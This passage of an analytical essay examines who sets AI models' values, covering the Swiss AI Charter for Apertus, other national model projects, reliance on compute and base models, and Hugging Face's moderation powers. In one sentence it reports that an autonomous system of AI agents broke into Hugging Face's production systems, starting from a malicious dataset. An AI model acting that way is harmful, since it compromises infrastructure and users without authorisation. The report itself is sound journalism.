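The charter has 11 articles, each with several numbered clauses. Many of them would suit any chatbot, such as those on giving accurate answers, refusing harmful requests, and not pretending to be human. Others are recognizably Swiss. The model should avoid taking sides too soon, prefer local and decentralized solutions, and build consensus "rather than promoting winner-take-all outcomes".

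Under one clause, the model should encourage steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical change. This is a political position, though it may sound neutral to people who are content with how Switzerland works. Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections only in 1971, and many of them would have preferred faster change.

The charter has an article on what to do when values conflict, which the list of principles that Americans wrote for Anthropic in 2023 lacks. Suppose a user asks Apertus about *sallekhana*, the Jain vow to fast to death. Several clauses favor respect, since the model should accept different world-views as legitimate and avoid paternalism. But if there are signs of self-harm, it should warn the user and direct them to professional help. Under the article on conflicts, the model should then be open about the tension and presume against anything irreversible.

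The answer will probably explain the vow, note the disagreement and mention where to get help, which is better than a helpline number alone. A Jain might still object that the vow is not self-harm at all, and the charter has no procedure for deciding who is right.

### Whether anyone asked the Swiss

After drafting the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each person read the charter's 11 articles in random order and said how far a chatbot should follow each one.

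Across the charter's articles, an average of 97.3 percent of respondents who took a position agreed. Counting those who were neutral or unsure lowers the figure to about 91 percent. The least popular article, on not giving licensed professional advice, had the support of 92.6 percent of those who took a position. The researchers concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. It had no comparison group, and people in Portugal or Japan would probably also want chatbots to be accurate and avoid harm. Participants could not propose an article, choose between two drafts or decide a hard case. The results of a second task, in which they ranked the 11 articles by importance, also fit the conclusion poorly. Verified facts and sound reasoning came first, and collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss article, came last.

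Even a better survey would have been only a consultation, because the team could keep an article that people disliked. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 experiment had at least supplied many of the principles themselves, while the Swiss residents reacted to a finished text.

### How another model applies the charter

The charter affects Apertus mainly through preference training, which comes after the model has learned to follow instructions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe how this worked for the first version:

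1. Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted prompts by whether the answer depends on a person's ideology. It marked 72,698 as controversial, once the team had added some from other collections, and 380,537 as ordinary.
2. Five Llama and Qwen models answered the controversial prompts while playing many different characters, including one based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten answers of its own to each.
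3. Qwen3-32B then read the full charter and scored every answer from 1 to 9, without explaining its reasons.
4. Further training made high-ranking answers more likely and low-ranking ones less likely.

The score is an average, weighted by how likely the judge is to give each number. If Qwen has a 50 percent chance of giving 8, 30 percent of giving 7 and 20 percent of giving 5, the score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.1. Training then converts the score into a rank. If 7.1 equals or exceeds the scores of eight of Apertus's own ten answers, the reward is 0.8.

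Only about 16 percent of the prompts went through this process. A different model judged answers to the rest by general standards of quality, which it had learned from millions of examples of what people and other models preferred. Whether the charter is used therefore depends on whether Qwen classes a prompt as controversial, and its classifications matched volunteers' labels 73 percent of the time. If Qwen mistook a question about *sallekhana* for an ordinary medical one, the charter would not be used to judge the answer.

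The judge also has to interpret the text, and "neutral" has no single obvious meaning when the question is about Taiwan or Tibet. Alibaba trained Qwen under Chinese law. There is no evidence that this distorted the scores, but a state that wants its own model to reflect its own values has reason to check. By May 2026, Schlag was describing a variety of open-weight judges, which should reduce the influence of any one company. He also said that Apertus learned its behavior without direct human feedback.

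The researchers tested the judge by having Qwen make good answers steadily worse, adding false facts, typing errors or gaps, and then checking whether the scores fell in the right order. Comparing two answers worked slightly better than scoring each alone, so they used comparisons to rank the five best answers. But the tests covered only faults of quality, and a judge that can detect a missing conclusion may still be unable to tell a fair account of the war in Ukraine from a slanted one.

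There is good evidence that the charter was part of Apertus's training, but little evidence of its effect on the model. The Swiss team does not appear to have published a comparison of Apertus with and without the charter, like the one Anthropic made between its two constitutions.

After release, the charter depends on whoever runs the model. The team recommends a system prompt that includes a summary of the charter, but operators can ignore this. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang argues that governance must continue as a model is adapted, because each adaptation may move the model away from its original values. She also argues that diversity in AI teams must include power over decisions.

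### The promised public process

The team presented its draft as open to revision. It promised "participatory refinement" in the preamble, and in its first report it announced a "democratized process" that would invite other institutions and communities to help revise the text. The July 2026 conference paper still described that plan in the future tense and listed gathering people's varied preferences as a task for later versions. In his May talk, Schlag said the charter reflects "our current view" of how AI models should behave. EPFL's announcement of version 1.5 covers images, audio and better reasoning but does not mention the charter.

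Switzerland already has a method it could use, the citizens' assembly. EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* describes plans for an assembly of 40 people, representative of the French-speaking region, who would meet for four days. It took place in 2025, the year the charter appeared. According to EPFL's report, participants did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on how much AI systems can decide on their own. These views are close to the charter's article on human agency, but there is no sign that anyone asked the assembly to write, amend or approve that article.

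The claim about culture is thus partly true of Apertus, though the claim about citizens so far describes only an intention. On culture, the team made unusual efforts to support Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers and would interest few companies, and told the model to spell German the Swiss way. But cultural knowledge is not unique to national models. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored higher than the Apertus model of the same size on a group of cultural knowledge tests, one of them about Switzerland.

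### How the European projects make decisions

The large European projects are less explicit about values than Apertus, and they divide authority in different ways.

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centers with a budget of 37.4 million euros, of which the European Union pays 20.6 million. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) mentions AMD's ownership but does not discuss it. In its first year, the consortium mostly built datasets, tests and small trial models. It planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters and then a larger one, though Hajič said the consortium still needed more computing time.

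OpenEuroLLM has 20 partners, so no single member can easily impose its values on the model, but nobody has an obvious mandate to set them either. The choice of a safety dataset can then pass as a technical matter for whichever team handles post-training. The project names transparency, openness and community collaboration as its guiding values, which are about how the partners work and offer little help in deciding what a model should tell a Polish teenager about abortion.

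EuroLLM is a smaller and earlier project, in which universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh and elsewhere worked with companies such as the translation firm Unbabel. Its researchers set out to cover all 24 official EU languages and have released several models. They decide how the models behave, but their aims concern languages, and they do not appear to have written a constitution.

Domyn, an Italian company that sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry, leads the EUROPA consortium, which won the Commission's competition. The other members are two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organization, as 葉 reported in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026). The consortium expects to release a model of about 500 billion parameters in 2027. The prize was up to 2.5 percent of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for one year.

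Domyn (2026) also promises a model that reflects Europe's values but names no document that will define them. Yet the Commission required more than 400 billion parameters, and EuroHPC JU (2026), the public body that runs the supercomputers, wanted a model that would outperform the state of the art. Since the Commission could specify the number of parameters, it could also have required a public constitution and a procedure for amending it.

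On December 2, 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Lab, a nonprofit that should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at more than a billion euros. Private partners have pledged 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and public partners are contributing computing time. With that much private money, the lab will have to satisfy its funders as well as voters. Its founders could still settle who decides its models' values before they train one, which is much easier than changing the arrangement afterward.

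### Singapore, Chile, South Korea and the Emirates

Another difficulty with national programs is that the people a model serves may not be citizens of the state that pays for it.

The staff of AI Singapore, a government-funded program, make the main decisions about SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asia. Fewer than 1 percent of the region's nearly 700 million people live in Singapore. The company GoTo has adapted a copy of the model, and Indonesians who dislike how SEA-LION handles a question about Islam can do the same, but they can't vote for the government that funds AI Singapore.

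Latam-GPT has a similar gap. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, and contributors from across Latin America supply data and expertise. President Gabriel Boric presented the model in February 2026, and José Antonio Kast, a political opponent, took office a month later. The election that changed Chile's government was about crime and migration, and neither candidate offered voters a choice about the model's values. Argentines and Peruvians could not vote in it.

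The South Korean program is a competition. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, all led by companies, and gave them computing power and other support. In January 2026 it dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver's model performed well, but the ministry ruled that it was not independent enough because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry was strict about foreign components but left each company to write its own rules about what its model should refuse.

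A fully open model can come from a country that is not a democracy. A state university in the United Arab Emirates, named after the country's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, makes the K2 models, which Schlag lists as fully open alongside Apertus and OLMo. Citizens cannot vote out their rulers. The only national assembly is advisory, and the rulers appoint half of its members.

| Model or program | Who sets the values | Public document that sets them |
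|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL | Swiss AI Charter |
| OpenEuroLLM | Partners in the consortium | None apparent |
| EuroLLM | The research team | None apparent |
| EUROPA | Probably Domyn and its partners | None announced |
| SEA-LION | Staff of AI Singapore | None apparent |
| Latam-GPT | CENIA and its collaborators | None apparent |
| South Korean program | The competing companies | No common one; the ministry's criteria mostly concern performance and independence |
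| K2 | Staff of a state university | None apparent |

Apertus stands out for having a document at all. This makes it easier to criticize than the others, which is to its credit.

### Does an elected government make a model democratic?

Advocates of public AI think democracies should not leave the technology to companies. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) presents Apertus as a big step toward a public alternative, which it describes as essential if AI is to benefit democracy. But voters do not necessarily control a model just because they elect the government that pays for it.

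In Switzerland, the route from a voter to an answer is as follows:

1. Voters elect the parliament.
2. Parliament elects the government, called the Federal Council, and approves money for the federal universities.
3. The Federal Council appoints the ETH Board.
4. The ETH Board supervises ETH Zurich and EPFL and distributes the money.
5. Researchers at the two universities write the charter and train the model.
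6. Another AI model decides how well each answer fits the charter.

Long chains of delegation are normal in government. Voters control health policy in a meaningful sense without voting on vaccine doses. Delegation works when the people at the top give instructions, or at least watch the result and correct it. Neither seems to have happened here. Swiss voters gave parliament no instructions about chatbots, and there is no public record of parliament, the Federal Council or the ETH Board deciding any line of the charter. The chain passed down control over the budget, but the model's values were only added at step 5.

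Politicians had good reason to stay out. The Swiss constitution guarantees academic freedom, and few people would want a minister to tell researchers how a model should describe the minister's party. But the same independence also keeps voters from influencing Apertus. The claim that the model is democratic because the state funds it is therefore in tension with the claim that it is trustworthy because the state doesn't interfere.

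Swiss citizens vote directly on federal issues on up to four days a year, but none of these votes has been about Apertus. A citizen who collects 50,000 signatures can force a vote on a new law, but the Apertus charter is not a law. The remaining route is a popular initiative, which takes 100,000 signatures and amends the constitution, far too much effort to correct a clause about paternalism.

More direct voting would not help everyone, however. In March 2021, 51.2 percent of Swiss voters approved a ban on covering the face in public, which mainly affected a small number of Muslim women. If the nation voted on how Apertus should describe *sallekhana*, the country's few Jains would have almost no influence over the result. Researchers who don't need to win votes may treat a minority better than the majority would, as the work on Romansh suggests, but if they treat it worse, the minority has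 no way to remove them.

The link to democracy is weakest in states without free elections, and these states can be the most explicit about values. Since 2023, Chinese rules for public AI services have required that generated content uphold "core socialist values". These rules are public, have legal force and determine how models behave, and no project in the table has an equivalent document. The state decides which values the models follow, the models reflect an official version of the national culture, and citizens have no free vote on either.

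### What public law adds

Defenders of public models reply, with good reason, that democratic states offer remedies that no volunteer project can. BigScience had no parliament to question ministers and refuse money, no auditors to examine the accounts, no right for people to request documents, and no courts to overturn its decisions.

The reply is persuasive about how the state uses a model. Under the rule of law, the asylum seekers whom the immigration agency screened with BLOOM could appeal its decisions, and a court could ask how the agency reached them. The Swiss canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and someone harmed by a bad translation could probably challenge the decision that relied on it.

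But that remedy exists because the state used the model, no matter who built it. The asylum seekers could appeal the same way if the agency had used Claude. Suing the developers of a public model over its values would be much harder. Public bodies have to respect fundamental rights, so a Jain might argue that a federal university had trained a model to discriminate. She would have to show that a sentence from a chatbot had violated her rights, and that the university was responsible for it even though a hospital ran the model. No Swiss court appears to have decided such a case.

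Swiss broadcasting law suggests a more practical approach, in which an independent authority judges whether programs were fair and ministers cannot edit the news. A viewer who thinks that a program misrepresented the facts or discriminated against a group can complain to an ombudsman, and then to the authority. A viewer whom the program does not directly concern needs the support of at least 20 other people. The authority can find that the broadcaster broke the law, and either side can appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

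A similar body could hear complaints about Apertus. Twenty-one residents might submit a set of the model's answers about *sallekhana*. The body would compare them with the charter, and if it ruled against the team, the team would have to correct the next version. The correction would not change copies already running on a hospital's computers. The residents would also have had no part in writing the charter, so a citizens' assembly would still need to adopt it first. The ETH Board could make both the complaints body and the assembly's adoption of the charter conditions of funding the next model.

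## Dependence on other people's computers and base models

The ETH Board could insist on a complaints body because Apertus needs its money. Any supplier that a project can't replace has similar power, and may use it for worse ends. A group has independence of means if no outsider can end its project, or change its rules, by withdrawing something it needs.

The owners of a supercomputer can refuse a group's next application, but they can't take back a model that the group has already trained and copied. A group that runs its model for the public on borrowed computers keeps depending on the lenders, because every answer uses computing power that they can withdraw.

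### What training takes, and who grants it

A processor-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. These are approximate totals for four models:

| Model | Processor-hours | Whose machine | How the project got the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 1.1 million | GENCI, a French public body | A public grant |
| Apertus (first version, main run) | 6 million | CSCS, the Swiss national center | An allocation from CSCS, a partner in the project |
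| Olmo 3.1 Think | 1.5 million | A private cluster; Ai2 relies on Google and Nvidia for computing | Ai2 dedicated the cluster to Olmo 3 |
| Lucie 7B, a French model | 0.6 million | GENCI | About 5 percent of a year's hours on one section of the machine |

The Olmo figure is based on Ai2's report that it used 1,024 processors for about 56 days, then 224 for another 21. At $2 per processor-hour, the first period cost $2.75 million. The Lucie figure comes from *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

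Newer processors do more in an hour, so the totals in processor-hours understate how much training has grown. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). *BLOOM* reports 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, so by that rule training took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. *Apertus* reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for its larger model, about 17 times as many, in less than six times the processor-hours.

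Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish processor-hours for their leading models. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model, from late 2024, at $5.576 million. At $2 per processor-hour, that would buy about 2.8 million hours, less than half of what Apertus used. A public supercomputer can therefore supply enough time for a training run of that size. But DeepSeek's figure excludes salaries and most experiments, and large companies can afford many more attempts. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported a projection that OpenAI would burn through $14 billion in 2026, about 5,000 times the cost of those 56 days of work on Olmo 3.

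Groups must apply for time on a public supercomputer, officials or reviewers choose among the applicants, and each award runs out. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) acknowledges three separately numbered grants from EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers. In December 2025 the OpenEuroLLM consortium won more than 10 million processor-hours on four EuroHPC machines. Its technical lead, Sampo Pyysalo, said this would "allow the project to continue" (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The consortium already had staff and a budget, but these were not enough to train its main models.

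Awards also come with conditions. BigScience's hosts could veto its uses of their machine, and the EUROPA competition set a minimum size for the winner's model.

Apertus is in a stronger position because CSCS, which runs the Alps supercomputer it was trained on, is one of the three institutions that make the model. But many research groups share Alps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the section Apertus used has 10,752 processors, and the project occupied up to 4,096 of them at once. According to EPFL, the main training for version 1.5 took roughly 2 million more processor hours, so the project needs more time on the shared machine for each new version.

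A group that loses its computing allocation may be unable to teach its model much new, but it could still change what the model refuses to do. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days spent training Olmo 3, even though Ai2 ran each stage several times. A group could rent machines for a smaller job of this kind, so a public computing center that refuses an application has less power over the values of a finished model than over whether the group can train another.

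### Who pays when the public asks questions

Tan and Vincent (2025) call a model's published parameters, or open weights, "inert" until somebody supplies the computers, tools and interfaces to use them. Companies cover part of the cost of supplying these with investors' money and discounted computing from their partners, Axios reported. Even the online version of BLOOM ran on 16 processors in Google's cloud in the United States.

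Supercomputer centers are poorly suited to hosting chatbots because they schedule large research tasks, whereas a chatbot needs spare capacity at all hours. CSCS (2026) announced a service for Apertus 1.5, but only for its own users and, through them, Swiss academics. Swisscom has offered the model to people in Switzerland. For most of the world, Apertus's official host is the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service that also runs other countries' public models.

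The Utility opened with Apertus in September 2025. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that the Utility set aside more than 115,000 processor-hours for the first month, or about 160 processors running continuously. The suppliers included Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute, CSCS, AI Singapore and an Australian public computing center.

Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that AWS provided 24 processors in Zurich for three months, which used about $124,000 in credits. The team chose 24 processors to serve a target of about 2,500 simultaneous users. At the same rate, serving a million simultaneous users would cost about $50 million every three months. A large service would get better prices, but few foundations could pay that for long.

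Actual use was much lower. Public AI counted more than 15,000 users in the first week. The notes of a project meeting that November, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), list 1,534 active users but describe the number as not very reliable.

According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), donated processor time and advertising subsidies support free access to the utility, and the organizers hope that states and institutions will provide stable funding later. Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation fund the organization.

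The Utility has already kept running after one loss of support. The AWS credits covered the service until the end of November 2025. The team then added cheaper machines with Intel processors, which suit small models, and in July 2026 the Utility was still the international host of Apertus. But those machines were also in Amazon's cloud, so this doesn't show that the Utility could manage without Amazon. Better evidence is that much of the traffic had been going to Exoscale and a German supercomputing center before the engineers moved most of the Utility's traffic to Zurich for a demonstration, and they could presumably move it back.

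Besides lending processors, Amazon supplies the filters that the Utility set up to screen traffic for personal information, abuse and attempts to hijack the model. If a filter mistook a question about *sallekhana*, the Jain fast to death, for abuse, the user might get no answer, regardless of the Swiss charter. The Utility's operators can change the filters, and there is no sign that Amazon has tried to influence Apertus's answers. Still, relying on Amazon fits awkwardly with Public AI's aim, stated in *Become an Inference Partner*, of working "outside the orbit of big tech".

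No single supplier could easily end the Utility, which is a strength. But its suppliers mostly donate their computing time, and users have no right to further donations.

### Starting from another developer's model

A group can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from someone else's base model. Many national and community projects do. SpeakLeash built early versions of its Polish model, Bielik, on models from the French company Mistral, and Chile's CENIA built Latam-GPT on Meta's Llama. AI Singapore has changed the starting point of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asia, several times:

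| SEA-LION version | Base models | Their makers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3.5 | Llama and Gemma | Meta and Google |
| 4 | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | Google and Alibaba |
| 4.8 | Nemotron 3 | Nvidia |

*SEA-LION* (2025) describes version 3, and *OpenSeal* (2026) traces versions 3.5 and 4. For version 4.8, AI Singapore reports in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) that it gave the larger model 187 hours of further pretraining on 32 processors, or about 6,000 processor-hours, a thousandth of what Apertus needed. After this and post-training, the model's average score on tests in seven regional languages rose from 49 to 63, and its Tamil score rose from 22 to 56. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 processor-hours for an Indian model, still less than 1 percent of the Apertus figure.

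Groups that save money by adapting an existing model give up some control over the result. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) argues that an adapted model inherits its base's knowledge, associations, memorized text, license and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Câmara runs a company with a competing design, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but parts of it are easy to check. For example, Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires the name of any distributed adaptation to begin with "Llama", and AI Singapore's version 3 is named Llama-SEA-LION.

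The tokenizer affects how much speakers of different languages pay. Câmara counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With the newest commercial tokenizer he tested, from 2024, the Amharic text needed 6.8 times as many tokens as the English, so it would cost 6.8 times as much for a user who pays by the token. SEA-LION's move to Nvidia's model made this problem worse for speakers of Khmer, Lao and Tamil, because the new tokenizer cuts those languages into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. AI Singapore kept the new tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained.

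Even projects that train models from scratch rely on other developers' work. Apertus uses a tokenizer from Mistral, with 47 of its 131,072 entries changed. Its developers also used Alibaba's Qwen to score answers against the Swiss charter.

A company can stop publishing new base models, but it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. AI Singapore has used models from four companies, so none of them could easily end SEA-LION by no longer publishing new ones. The project still depends on at least one company continuing to publish strong models, and it has to accept whatever that company trained into them.

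### Whether inherited values survive further training

How much this matters depends on whether a group can replace the values it inherits. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. They wrote short scenarios about conflicts between countries, such as one shooting down another's aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably and swapped the countries' roles, then kept the 31 scenarios that gave the most consistent results.

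Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. On a scale of favoring China where 0 is neutral, the base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 and Alibaba's chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's country or region, though only Qwen ended up strongly pro-China. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also traces Qwen 2.5's unusual handling of sensitive Chinese topics to post-training.

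These results suggest that a community should start from a company's base model rather than its chat version. But Bladon and Bent tested small models, using questions that forced a choice between two countries. They accept that the base models may have had leanings that these questions didn't bring out.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did find political leanings in base models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports a strong correlation between the political stances in training text and those that models express. Most of the base models already showed this pattern, and it persisted through post-training.

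The most detailed evidence of persistence comes from reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The Llama and Gemma base models differed in the same way.

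Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with the same data and settings. Reducing the gap substantially took about 100,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which would be over 3,300 hours of human work at two minutes per pair. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

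*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that some values change quickly in training. The researchers trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, each on one of two public sets of sample answers, and tested them throughout with 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. One set, made of real chatbot conversations, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9 percent of training. The other set made the same model more supportive of immigration.

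Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then changed the models' stances only slightly, mostly because the two answers in each pair expressed similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs whose answers clearly disagreed, this training could also change the model's stance.

The findings are compatible. A group can easily change an answer if it knows what it wants and writes examples that show it. A Jain council could probably train a borrowed model to explain *sallekhana* respectfully with a modest set of good answers. The council is much less likely to notice a general preference in the model for personal freedom over family ties. That preference might affect the model's answer to a family whose grandmother wants to begin the fast, and it might differ between versions built on Llama and Gemma.

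The council couldn't avoid this by looking for a neutral base model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that none exists, because the choice of training text favors some norms over others. Training from scratch would let the council choose the text, but would take millions of processor-hours and far more writing than Jains have produced.

### How much dependence is too much

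It is fair to object that every center depends on others, so none would pass a test of complete independence. Towns rely on state grants and buy electricity from companies, yet they still govern themselves. Garrido-Merchán's principles for AI commons include Ostrom's idea of nesting small units inside larger ones. The large companies also need processors, investors and cloud partners.

But a town has protections that BigScience lacked. It can usually raise taxes, and a legal formula often sets its state grants, so an official who dislikes the town's parking rules can't cancel the grants. Where a state can cancel grants at will, the town governs itself only on matters that state officials don't care about. Dependence defeats self-government when the supplier is free to withdraw, the group can't find a replacement before the project fails, and losing the supplier would stop the group from making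 or applying its rules.

The last condition matters because some losses are only inconvenient. Debian's *Inference Portal* describes a service, sponsored by one company, Scaleway, that lets Debian's volunteers use language models. If Scaleway withdrew, the volunteers would lose a useful tool, but Debian could still make and enforce every rule it has now. BigScience failed the test because its reliance on Jean Zay and Hugging Face's staff was more serious.

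SEA-LION mostly passes on base models because its developers have shown that they can switch, though public money from Singapore still funds the work. Apertus passes only if CSCS counts as part of the group, and even then the group needs the ETH Board's money. The Public AI Utility is a borderline case because it has several suppliers but could not quickly replace them all if donors lost interest.

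Users could also pay for the computers. Inference Cooperative is a project of Metagov, the organization that sponsors Public AI. It charges members from $5 a month and gives each of them a vote and $15 of monthly computing credit. A member who pays the minimum and uses all the credit costs the cooperative up to $10 a month more than they pay, and the cooperative says members will have to decide together how to change the prices as use grows. Members can vote on which models to use, but other people trained those models, and the votes don't change their parameters. A group that pays its own bills can still switch to another host.

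A group that relies on gifts can protect itself by keeping copies of its model, testing a second host, and saving enough money to last through a move. The AWS processors in Zurich cost about $41,000 a month, so a reserve of $250,000 would have paid for six months.

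## Model hubs and the rules they impose

A group that can pay for its own computers still needs a way to distribute its model. Most open projects use a model hub, where people can also find and discuss models and datasets. The company that runs the hub becomes one of the outsiders whose recognition a community needs. It can undo a community's decision by removing a model the members wanted to publish, or by hosting a stranger's copy that breaks their rules.

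### Why so much depends on one company

Hugging Face has run the main hub for open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. Huang (2026) writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had over 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets by September 2026.

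Developers use Hugging Face partly because it normally stores and distributes public models for free, and distributing a large model is expensive. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters take up about 352 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thousand downloads would move 352 terabytes. At 5 cents a gigabyte, that would cost $17,600. Many programs also fetch a model from the hub automatically when the user types the model's name.

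In February 2026 the team behind llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models on ordinary laptops, joined Hugging Face. This gives the company less power than its model hub does, because anyone can fork llama.cpp.

Relying on a single host has risks. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Gil (2026) reported in *Hugging Face* that the attack began with a malicious dataset. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

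### What the hub can do to a model

Suppose a Jain council retrains an open model to describe *sallekhana*, the vow to fast to death, as a holy way to die, then uploads it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face can affect what happens next in several ways.

The company could apply its content policy. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reproduces the August 2023 version, which restricts content that promotes "high-risk activities" and gives self-harm and suicide as examples. Whether the council's model promotes suicide depends on whether the vow is suicide, which is the question the council wanted to answer for itself. The policy also covers violations of any applicable law, without specifying which country's. The company may also act on new risks that the policy doesn't list, according to *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks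 companies' terms.

The company has even broader power to remove models. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and to close an account with or without cause. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* shows that those terms were still in place in October 2026.

Gating is a milder measure that requires people to log in, accept a model's terms and share their contact details before they can download it. Developers usually choose to gate their models themselves. For Llama 2, Meta supplied a list of approved email addresses. A gate can help a community because a user who has clicked "agree" is easier to hold to a license. But the hub does not verify the contact details, so Gorwa and Veale suspect that some gates are "friction theatre".

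Hugging Face can warn users about a model without removing its files. Its staff can ask the developer to add disclaimers, and the hub displays the results of scans for malicious code by the security company Protect AI, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

The hub could also keep the council's model but make it hard to find. Its policy allows it to limit a model's visibility, and it decides which models appear on its popular pages. Gorwa and Veale could not tell how often it does this, because the hub does not routinely publish such decisions. Developers will notice if their model is removed, but they might mistake a lower ranking for a lack of interest.

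Each model's page has a license field, and uploaders can choose a standard license or write their own. The content policy restricts anything that violates an applicable license. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 32 percent specified a license and 18 percent reported anything about bias.

Finally, users must comply with American export controls and sanctions. The council cannot exempt a reader in a sanctioned country, even though it might want to reach Jains everywhere. Other governments also restrict access, as China's did when it blocked Hugging Face in 2023.

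### Who writes the policy and who hears an appeal

Hugging Face's staff write its community policy, and users do not vote on it. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says that people from several of the company's teams drafted that year's version, with consent as a core value, and invites users to email their comments. The company can change the policy by posting a new version, and anyone still using the site ten days later is treated as having accepted it, as ConductAtlas notes.

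If someone objected to the council's model, the complaint would go through these steps:

1. The objector reports the model from its page and gives a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion.
2. The staff consider three things that Hugging Face lists: where the model came from, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it.
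3. They can leave the model alone, ask for changes, restrict access, remove the model or suspend the account.
4. If the council disagrees, it can email a complaint to the company. ConductAtlas finds no deadline for resolving complaints and no notice period before a suspension.
5. A developer who is still dissatisfied can take the case to a certified dispute-settlement body under the EU's Digital Services Act. The company commits to taking part in good faith, ConductAtlas reports, but these bodies cannot impose a binding decision.

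The council could appeal, but the first appeal would go to the company that made the decision. The second appeal relies on European law, so a council in India probably could not use it. The council could also sue in New York City within a year, though the terms generally cap the company's liability at $50 for a free service.

A developer accused of copyright infringement has a clearer procedure than one accused of publishing a harmful model. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the developer can send a counter-notice, and the complainant then has 14 business days to take legal action. No comparable rule requires someone who calls a model harmful to prove it or drop the complaint.

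Developers can influence a host's rules. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a security researcher's code in 2021 because it exploited flaws in Microsoft's software. Developers protested, and GitHub published a draft rule on such code, then narrowed it after they commented. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest takedowns of software that supposedly bypasses copyright protection.

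### From GPT-4chan to the singing Xi Jinping

Hugging Face had no content policy for models when its first major controversy began. In June 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, which he had made by training EleutherAI's open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful forum. He had already let the model post there over 30,000 times. EleutherAI had no practical way to stop him from using GPT-J this way.

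Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the experiment but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the feature that let people try it in a browser. The staff eventually blocked all access, explaining that they could not find a license or gate that would limit the model to research. Gorwa and Veale point out that much of this debate took place on the model's public page, where Kilcher could defend his work. Hugging Face published a content policy that August.

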